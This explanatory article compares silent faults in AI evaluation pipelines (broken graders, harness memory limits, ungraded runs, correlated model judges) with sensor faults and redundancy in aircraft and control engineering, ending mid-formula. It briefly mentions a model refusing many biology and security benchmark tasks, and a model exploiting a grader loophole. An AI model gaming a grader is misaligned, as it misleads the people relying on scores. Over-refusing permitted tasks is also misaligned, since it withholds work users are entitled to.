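# Detecting when an AI evaluation has quietly failed

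## What an AI evaluation measures and how it fails without an error message

In an AI evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, judge what it does with them, and combine the judgements into a score, usually the percentage of tasks the model completed. Developers use these scores to compare models, choose what to work on, and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Like a thermometer or an airspeed sensor, an evaluation is a measuring instrument that can keep producing believable readings after something inside it breaks.

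OpenAI uses evaluation results to inform its decisions on deployment and safety, according to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its post about finding many broken tasks in a popular coding test. If a test understates a model's dangerous skills or overstates its good behaviour, a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Even small errors matter, because a few percentage points often separate the models at the top of a ranking, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* notes that such scores increasingly guide the choice of which model to deploy.

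### From a task to a score

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and its reported score. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests AI models on technical jobs done on a computer's command line. One of its tasks, query-optimize, concerns a database query and consists of instructions, a prepared computer environment and some tests of the result. A program called the harness gives the model the instructions and tools and records what it does. The full log of the model's many steps is called the transcript. A grader, here a program that runs the tests, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Finally, a calculation averages this verdict with those on the other tasks.

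The query-optimize task was itself faulty because its instructions asked for PostgreSQL while its tests expected Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect. A model that followed the instructions could fail, and the pipeline would record an ordinary failure. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including this one. Most of the models rerun on it scored higher, one by 12.1%.

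At the harness stage, something as ordinary as a memory limit can distort the scores. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ones. Their system shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, while the official set-up tolerated short spikes. The engineers ran the same model on the same tasks under six resource settings. Between the strictest setting and no limit, the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Only part of that rise came from fixing infrastructure errors. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the success rate stayed within the noise, since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory made the task easier by letting the model try approaches that it could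 not have used before.

The third stage is the model, and the one that answers may not be the one named in the results. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, refuses many tasks that touch on biology or computer security. When the testing company Vals AI evaluated it, two other Claude models stood in on refused tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 85.02% with their help and 79.03% if every assisted task counts as a failure. On another test, SRE Bench, the other models took part in 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Vals AI published both figures, so readers can see the difference. Such a switch can be harder to notice elsewhere. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's coding software noted it only in a separate log entry, which evaluators had to search for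 to learn which model had answered. A company that sells access to a model could also serve a smaller or compressed version under the same name, a possibility that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines.

Graders can be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, one reason was that the grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

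A grader can also fail to run at all. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined results from HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents (models that use tools over many steps). In one of its tests, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL had run nine models with both agent software written for this test and its own general-purpose software. On tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose version scored 13 points lower. The gap came from ungraded conversations, though it could easily be read as evidence that general-purpose software is less accurate. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit before that happened. The grader had run on 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised version, and the pipeline had stored the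 rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations by the test's own rule, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed.

An average score can also mislead when it leaves out some of the problems. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model solves 334 of 477 problems, which is 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would do on the other 23. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. It also regraded saved outputs and found that changing only the reporting rule could move a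 score by 20.9 points.

An evaluation can fail without crashing because a wrong score can still be a valid value. Software that checks only whether a value has the right form will accept a zero for a task or an average of 30%, since both are legitimate results. Ordinary software tests either pass or fail, but *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 evaluation harnesses, points out that the same sort of bug in an evaluation may appear only as a small shift in an average. Liu adds that each component in the HAL case was reasonable by itself. The errors came from how the components interacted.

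### Reading, bias and noise

Engineers describe a sensor's output with a short equation:

reading = true value + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a measurement's error that changes at random from one reading to the next. Bias is a constant offset from the true value. For an evaluation, the true value would be the share of tasks of a certain kind that the model can complete under stated conditions.

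Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make the model's output least random. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise. If the runs are independent, averaging nine of them cuts the standard deviation to a third, from 1.5 points to 0.5. Averaging does not reduce bias, however. HAL could have rerun its general-purpose agent a hundred times and measured the 0.30 score more precisely, but the bias would have remained.

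### Sensor faults and their counterparts

*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the output when nothing unusual is happening in the system under test. It expresses most of the standard faults as changes to the equation above. Saturation comes from the list in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024). In the table, X is the true value and the other letters stand for what the fault adds or substitutes.

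| Sensor fault | What the sensor reports | Nearest counterpart in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | X + b + noise | A grader that rejects some kind of correct answer |
| Drift | X + b(t) + noise, where b changes over time | Tasks or graders that change between one model's test and the next |
| Wrong gain | a × X + noise | Tasks that no model can pass, which shrink every real difference |
| Stuck reading | C + noise, whatever X is | A grader that gives the same verdict whatever the model did |
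| Saturation | X up to a limit, then only the limit | A test whose tasks every model solves |
| Dropout | Zero, or nothing | Attempts that crash or go ungraded, stored as failures |

The matches are useful, but none is exact. For example, a kitchen scale with a bias of 50 grams still ranks two apples correctly, because the error is the same for both. The HAL error differed between models. The missing grades lowered o4-mini's score by 20 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 8, so comparing two models on the same faulty evaluation does not reliably cancel the error.

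Sensor drift is usually gradual, and Domajnko (2024), in *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy*, notes that it is hard to see at first. Evaluations tend to change abruptly. Nine Terminal-Bench tasks relied on outside software or websites that changed after the test was built. A new release of τ²-bench, another test, revised the success criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old attempts, 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction, and the models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points.

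A gain error multiplies the score by the wrong factor. If a fifth of the tasks in a test are impossible, a model that improves by 10 points on the sound ones will gain only 8 on the whole test. The clearest case on HAL is its cost column, which counted some model calls twice. One run appears at $149.98, although its logged calls total $74.99, and both figures are plausible. The error exactly doubled the cost of 70 of the 134 runs and did not affect 46. This is worse than a uniform error, which would have preserved the ranking of runs by cost.

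*Position* (2026), a paper that draws on the construction of an evaluation harness, describes a case in which two parts of the software interpreted a message differently and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. The harness was stuck on one reading, as a thermometer can be. An engineer can spot a stuck thermometer from the flat line on its recording, but testers often measure each model only once, so they have no series of readings in which to notice the problem.

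Saturation is the loosest match of the six, because the verdicts on a saturated task may all be correct. Terminal-Bench's developers call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of each model family solves it five times out of five. They remove such tasks because they no longer distinguish between models.

Finally, dropout is easier to miss in an evaluation than in a machine. A pressure reading of zero from a running engine is obviously wrong, but a score of zero on a hard task is plausible. In the audit by Masters and colleagues, 11 entries included severe failures in the score, and 31 dropped failed runs without showing how many.

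### Faults and wrong concepts

A pipeline can also work as intended and still measure the wrong thing. A test of short programming puzzles may grade every puzzle correctly and still be a poor guide to how well a model maintains a large program. Zhao and colleagues separate the question of whether a test captures the intended concept from the question of whether the software carries out the measurement correctly. The subject here is mostly the second question.

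A widely used library offered a measure of how well two regions of an image overlap, but its formula left out the areas that a model had marked by mistake, so it computed recall instead. This is a fault because the software departed from its specification. If the designers had chosen recall on purpose and presented it as overlap, checking the code against its specification would have found nothing wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) similarly separates failures that a competent engineer could catch without knowing what a test is for from failures that require thought about the concept. The first category includes a test of sensitivity to changed wording in which the supposedly changed question reaches the scorer identical to the original, so the model looks perfectly steady.

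It isn't always clear what counts as a fault. A memory limit is a fault when it accidentally stops a sound attempt, but a tester could also set one deliberately to reward solutions that use little memory. When a model exploits a loophole, the grader may be working exactly as coded. NIST, the US standards institute, judges such cases by the evaluator's intent, since an unintended solution can mean that the evaluation isn't measuring what its makers think.

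### Detection, isolation and accommodation

Engineers divide the response to faults into steps. Detection is finding that something is wrong, fault isolation is finding which part has failed, and accommodation is continuing to operate safely with a known fault, for example by ignoring one sensor or widening the margin of error.

When Liu regraded four saved telecom files from τ²-bench, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points and the program reported no error. A companion file, recorded with a closely related agent, kept its original score when regraded. The relevant difference was the agent's name. The program recognised the name in the companion file but not the one in the other four, and for those four it rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. The HAL maintainers left the old numbers in place and marked the general-purpose agent's airline results as a lower bound, not directly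 comparable with the other agent's.

A check can report a fault that does not exist (a false alarm) or overlook one that does (a missed detection). The harness builders in *Position* came close to a false alarm. Scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, and they suspected their own software. But the limit was real, because the language model under test kept choosing the same component for its solutions, and solutions using that component could not score any higher.

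Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real faults. Suppose a tester reruns an old model and raises an alarm if the score has moved by more than 2 points. If each run has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the alarm will sound in roughly 35% of reruns with nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to 6 points cuts that to about one in 200, but a fault that lowers the score by 4 points will then go undetected five times out of six.

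The most significant challenge in their field, according to Jombo and colleagues, is telling a faulty sensor from a real change in the machine. If an engine thermometer climbs, the thermometer may be wrong or the engine may be hot. An engineer can check the thermometer in a bath of known temperature. Evaluations are harder to check because there is no model of known ability, and measuring a model's ability requires another evaluation that may have faults of its own. Software engineers know a version of this as the test oracle problem. As Zhao and colleagues put it, without an independent reference the harness's own output becomes the implicit truth. The people who caught the faults above got around this by comparing the first number with a second. A user checked the overlap measure against another implementation, Anthropic compared its scores with the official leaderboard, and Liu recomputed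 results from the raw logs.

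## Duplicate instruments: voting, and faults that all copies share

Engineers build the same kind of comparison into machines by fitting more than one sensor for the same quantity. They call this redundancy. If an aircraft has two airspeed sensors and one shows 250 knots while the other shows 200, a computer can detect that something is wrong, but not which sensor is right.

Detecting a disagreement is enough when the machine has a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give two examples with duplicate computer programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a delay and the crew uses backup procedures. Near Gothenburg, two programs control railway signals, and the signals turn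 red if the programs disagree.

Three sensors can also identify the faulty one, provided that only one is faulty. If they show 250, 252 and 200 knots, the computer can reject the 200. In general, identifying f faulty sensors takes at least 2f + 1 sensors. Ali AP, Babu and John (2025) show why fewer are not enough in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*. Suppose two of four sensors may be faulty, and two read x while the other two read y. Either pair could be the faulty one, and the computer cannot tell which from the readings.

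### Median, threshold and delay

A voting system needs a rule for which value to pass on. The average is a poor choice because one bad sensor can move it a long way. For readings of 250, 252 and 90 knots, the average is about 197, but the median, or middle value, is 250. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the Shuttle's designers first planned to discard any input that was too far from the others, take the middle value of three good inputs, and average when only two remained.

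"Too far" has to be defined numerically, because working sensors also differ slightly. Ali AP and colleagues assume that a working sensor is always within δ of the true value. Two working sensors can then be up to 2δ apart, so only a larger gap proves that one of them is faulty. Smaller faults can therefore go undetected. Suppose δ is 2 knots and the true speed is 250 knots. If two working sensors both read 252 and a faulty one reads 256, the gap is exactly 2δ, so the fault is not detected even though the faulty sensor's error of 6 knots is three times the permitted one.

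The Shuttle's designers based their thresholds on the noise. They allowed a reading to be three standard deviations from normal. They allowed two sensors to differ by √2 times as much, because the noise of both contributes to the difference. If the noise is normally distributed, two healthy sensors will exceed that limit in 0.27% of comparisons, so a computer that compares them 20 times a second would raise a false alarm about three times a minute.

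Designers therefore usually require a disagreement to last before rejecting a channel. Davis (1987), in *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, compared several voting programs for a helicopter control system that takes 20 readings a second. One of them rejects a channel only after its average difference from the others has been outside a 4% tolerance for 20 readings, or one second. The channel can return once it has stayed within the tolerance for 40 readings. A longer wait means fewer false alarms, but it keeps a faulty channel in the vote longer. Until the channel is rejected, the median limits the damage, as long as most of the other channels are sound.

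Voting can remove a working sensor. The Shuttle's rate gyros measured how fast it was turning, which in orbit was normally close to zero. A gyro stuck at zero therefore agreed with the working ones, and comparing even four gyros could not reveal the fault. NASA explains that the system could later reject a working gyro as a result, or two working gyros if two others were stuck. The engineers' first fix prevented this, but it made the system switch between gyros so often that the thrusters used much more fuel. The final solution was far more complicated than the original plan.

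### One cause, several failures

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability of 0.001 of failing during a flight. The vote can go wrong if two or more fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

But failures often have a shared cause. Ice can block all of an aircraft's airspeed probes at once, as it did on Air France flight 447. When one cause disables several supposedly independent instruments, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The probability of losing them all this way is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Independent failures add a little under 3 in a million, so the total is about 53 in a million. This calculation is called the beta-factor model, where beta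 is the fraction of failures that are shared.

Adding more sensors of the same design barely helps. With five, three must fail before the vote can go wrong, so the independent part of the risk drops to about 1 in 100 million, but the common cause still contributes 50 in a million. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% helps much more, cutting the total for three sensors to about 13 in a million. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on this problem, starting with guidance in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

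Using dissimilar instruments can reduce the fraction of faults they share. An aircraft can measure its height from air pressure and by timing radio echoes from the ground, and a blocked air inlet will disturb only the pressure reading. But the two readings differ even when both instruments work correctly, because one gives height above sea level and the other gives height above the ground, so comparing them requires a correction or a wider threshold.

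### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so redundant software needs separately written versions. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. This could make software much more reliable if the teams make different mistakes, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

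Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program, which had already run on several million cases.

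The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs failed independently at those rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs. That happened on 1,255 inputs, ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Shared teaching did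 not explain the common faults they had analysed, since all of them appeared at both universities.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some of its supporters criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes, language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and people have started generating many from one specification.

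### What a second evaluator duplicates

When a second organisation repeats an AI evaluation, it duplicates some parts of the pipeline and reuses others.

| Part | How to duplicate it | What the copies usually share |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Use or write different software | Common libraries and official task environments |
| Access to the model | Use another provider, or run an open model locally | For a closed model, often the developer's own service |
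| Grader | Add another program, person or model | The answer key, and mistakes common to language models |
| Score calculation | Recompute the score from the raw records | The records |
| Tasks and answers | Write a new set | Nearly everything, because evaluators normally reuse the tasks |
| The model's training | Not possible | Any test answers in the training data |

Agreement between two evaluators is therefore good evidence about the top rows but very weak evidence about the bottom rows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, compared its results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with published scores for models from eight developers. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so only a gap larger than about 4 to 6 points would have been statistically significant. The comparison makes large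 reporting errors unlikely, but a wrong answer key would have affected both sets of scores alike. Epoch also warns that the analysis would not capture biases in its own method.

Larger gaps do occur. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 had a published score of 65% on the same test, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch had only these two results to compare. It suspected that different settings caused the gap but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often leave out the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

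Changing the harness can alter the score even when nothing is broken. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's engineers also saw scores change when they changed memory limits. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. This margin is similar to the 2δ by which two working sensors may differ.

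Testing the same model through a second provider can expose a fault more clearly. Epoch tested an open model, gpt-oss, through several providers. The model has three levels of reasoning effort, but through Amazon's service all three performed the same because the correct setting never reached the model. A tester who used only that service could have concluded that extra reasoning did not help the model.

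A second measurement can also support a surprising score. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a model called Astra with a score of 99.99% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the score was 98.6% in an earlier draft, and that some rival models' scores in the announcement also changed. One fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments before publication were normal and pointed out that the test's creator had independently measured 99.9% for Astra. That measurement used a particularly powerful set-up, so it supports the score only under those conditions.

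### OpenAI, Epoch AI and o3

An older disagreement shows that readings taken under different conditions can be hard to compare. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%.

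Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or given it more computing power per problem. The two runs also used different problem sets, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. Crouse adds that OpenAI tested a pre-release version of o3. *Nobody's perfect*, a news article on the episode, quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, who had said that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power spent on each answer.

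OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3. Epoch's Elliot Glazer noted that one was at most 10% and the other at least 25%, and that Epoch did not know what had produced the higher one. The lower score was consistent with Epoch's later measurement, so the two organisations may have disagreed very little under similar conditions. To separate the possible causes, a tester would have to change one condition at a time, for example by running the same model on the same problems with two computing budgets.

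Both organisations had also taken their problems from the same collection, and many were faulty. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version addressed errors in 42% and is dated June 12, 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Neither o3 score could have revealed these errors, because a second evaluator who reuses a faulty problem gets the same wrong verdict. For the main part of the old test, Epoch AI now rescales scores to allow for an error rate of 43%. If that rate held for the problems in Epoch's run, o3's 10% would become about 17.5%.

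### Panels of model graders

When answers are too varied for a simple program to check, evaluators often use a language model as the grader, or "judge". Some use several judges from different companies and take a majority vote. As with the 27 programs, the benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. The rate was 60% in a set of 71 models and 42% in a second set, of 349 models. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities.

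Newer work has found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors reduce the number of judges that a panel is really worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors, a standard formula gives

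effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones.

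The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too, but differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall from 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of it.

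Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs in one data set. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

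Adding dissimilar judges can make a panel more independent, but this helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. However, the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second data set, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

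Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. When Hossain and colleagues treated such votes as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons were statistically significant but lost that significance when each pair was counted once.

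A single judge can distort a ranking for the same reason. If it shares a model's wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't give credit for the right answer. The size of the error therefore depends on which model is being tested. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

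## Predicting one reading from the others

Besides sharing faults, duplicate sensors add expense, weight and bulk. Van Schalkwyk (1991), in *Control System Failure Monitoring Using Generalized Parity Relations*, mentions an estimate that a large, flexible structure in space would need about 200 sensors and other control components, too many to triplicate. But engineers can often check a sensor without duplicating it, because the quantities in a machine are related. Reppa, Polycarpou and Panayiotou (2016), in *Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, give the example of a building with thermometers in adjacent rooms. Once engineers know how the two temperatures usually relate, a reading that breaks the pattern suggests a fault.

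Engineers use a model of the system to predict one reading from the others, a method they call analytical redundancy. The difference between the actual reading and the predicted one is the residual.

### An airspeed sensor full of ice

An aircraft measures its speed through the air with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. The pressure in the tube rises as the aircraft flies faster. Ice crystals can block the tube and lower the measured pressure, usually for a minute or two. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, shows how such a blockage would affect the other readings on an Airbus A330. In its example, the aircraft is cruising against a 30-knot headwind when ice cuts the measured Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0.8 to 0.3.

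| Quantity | True value | Value with an iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

One false pressure alters every row because the computers derive the values from one another. They use the Mach number to correct the altitude and to work out the outside temperature, which in turn gives the true airspeed. Then they find the wind by comparing the true airspeed with the ground speed. The ground speed comes from the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's motion with accelerometers and gyroscopes and does not use the pitot probes. It is missing from the table, but both columns imply the same value:

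461 − 30 = 431 knots

182 + 249 = 431 knots

The aircraft's ground speed is still 431 knots, so either the wind has changed by 279 knots or the airspeed reading is wrong by that amount. Weather charts for the Air France flight showed an 85-knot jet stream to the west of the route. Strong winds were therefore possible, but a headwind does not suddenly turn into a 249-knot tailwind.

The false column adds up just as well as the true one, because the computer calculates whatever wind makes the sum right. The check works only with a separate estimate of the wind, such as a forecast or the value a minute earlier. If the forecast is a 30-knot headwind, the airspeed should be 431 + 30 = 461 knots, and the residual is 182 − 461 = −279 knots.

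The temperature helps to show which instrument is wrong. A blocked pitot probe explains both the absurd wind and the 23-degree rise in the calculated outside air temperature. A false ground speed would explain only the wind, because the temperature calculation does not use ground speed.

The A330's flight control computers have a simpler check of this type. Besides voting among three airspeeds, they react if the voted value falls by more than 30 knots in one second. In effect, they use each reading to predict the next. This can catch several probes icing up together, which a vote cannot, but it would miss a slower fall.

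### Parity equations

The same reasoning works for any set of related readings. Engineers write them as

y = Hx + f + noise

Here y is the list of readings and x is the list of true quantities, which nobody knows exactly. The matrix H converts any x into the readings healthy instruments would show. The list f contains the error from each faulty instrument and a zero for each healthy one.

For the aircraft, x consists of the true airspeed and the true wind, with a tailwind counted as positive. Each row of H shows how one reading depends on them:

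| Reading | Multiplier for airspeed | Multiplier for wind |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed from the pitot probe | 1 | 0 |
| Ground speed from the inertial system | 1 | 1 |
| Wind from the forecast | 0 | 1 |

The trick is to choose a set of weights V for which VH = 0. Multiplying the readings by V then gives

r = Vy = VHx + Vf + V × noise = Vf + V × noise

The unknown x has dropped out, so the residual r depends only on the fault and the noise. For the aircraft, V = (1, −1, 1) works. It means airspeed minus ground speed plus wind:

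Healthy probe: 461 − 431 − 30 = 0

Iced probe: 182 − 431 − 30 = −279

These are called parity equations, and Gustafsson (2005) analyses them in detail in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*. The number of independent equations is normally the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, in this case 3 − 2 = 1. Without the forecast, there would be two readings for two unknowns, and so no check. In the simplest case, three identical sensors share one unknown, H is a column of ones, and the parity equations compare the sensors in pairs.

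### Thresholds, moving systems and isolation

As in voting, the threshold depends on the noise. Suppose the wind forecast has a standard deviation of 15 knots and each of the two speed readings has one of 3 knots. The residual then has a standard deviation of √(15² + 3² + 3²), or about 15.6 knots, so a threshold of three standard deviations is about 47 knots. The iced probe produces a residual far above that, but a 30-knot error would usually go unnoticed. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the forecast, so a better airspeed sensor would barely improve the check. Reppa and colleagues use adaptive thresholds, which change with how much error a healthy system could produce at the time.

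With several residuals, Gustafsson first rescales them so that the noise in each is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of their squares then follows a chi-squared distribution. For two residuals, the probability of a false alarm is exp(−h²/2), where the threshold h is the permitted distance from zero. A threshold of 3 gives false alarms 1.1% of the time, four times the 0.27% rate for a single residual. Restoring that lower rate takes a threshold of about 3.44.

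In a moving system, the prediction has to include time. Van Schalkwyk's example is a vehicle with a known mass and a commanded force. If a motor pushes a 1,000-kilogram car with 2,000 newtons for half a second, the car should speed up by 1 metre per second. The residual is the new speed reading minus the old one, minus 1. A Kalman filter automates this. At each step it predicts the next reading, takes the difference between the actual and predicted readings as the residual, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reading, depending on how noisy the sensor is. Gustafsson shows that using this residual is roughly equivalent to writing parity equations for a short window of recent readings. But if a sensor drifts slowly and nothing else measures the same quantity, the filter's estimate can drift with it and the residuals stay small.

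A single residual can't identify the faulty part. In the car, the speed sensor may be wrong or the motor may be weaker than it should be. So engineers build several residuals, each sensitive to some faults but not others. With sensors A, B and C, a fault in C changes A − C and B − C but not A − B. Gustafsson simulated an electric motor with one residual for an error in the input voltage and another for an error in the speed sensor. The residuals separated the two faults in noise-free data, but even slight measurement noise made the residuals hard to interpret. Gustafsson's method treats the residuals as the coordinates of a vector and picks the fault whose expected direction is closest to the observed one.

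### Faults that leave the residual at zero

Some faults produce no residual however large they are. Suppose the fault has the form f = Hc, where c is any list of numbers with the same length as x. Then

Vf = VHc = 0

because V was chosen to make VH zero. More sophisticated statistics would not help, since the readings are now

y = Hx + Hc + noise = H(x + c) + noise

Healthy instruments would give exactly these readings if the true quantities were x + c. For example, if the airspeed and the ground speed both read 20 knots too high, the parity equation gives 20 − 20 + 0 = 0, and the readings are the same as those from an aircraft that really is flying 20 knots faster. Voting among three airspeed sensors fails for the same reason when a common cause makes them all read 50 knots low.

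It also follows that every residual has more than one possible explanation, because the faults f and f + Hc give the same residual. Engineers have to choose between them on other grounds, usually by preferring the explanation with the fewest faults. For example, when the residuals of all the sensors change at once, Van Schalkwyk's system attributes the change to a motor or other actuator, because all the sensors are unlikely to fail together. This is reasonable when the sensors have little in common, but a single cause that affects all of them could be mistaken for an actuator fault.

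Adding a different kind of reading can expose such a fault. For example, the ground speed and the forecast wind would reveal ice that had lowered all three pitot readings equally.

### One ability scale for many tests

AI evaluations have no equivalent of the law that ground speed equals airspeed plus wind. Researchers have to estimate the relations between tests from the scores of past models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

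score = σ(α(C − D))

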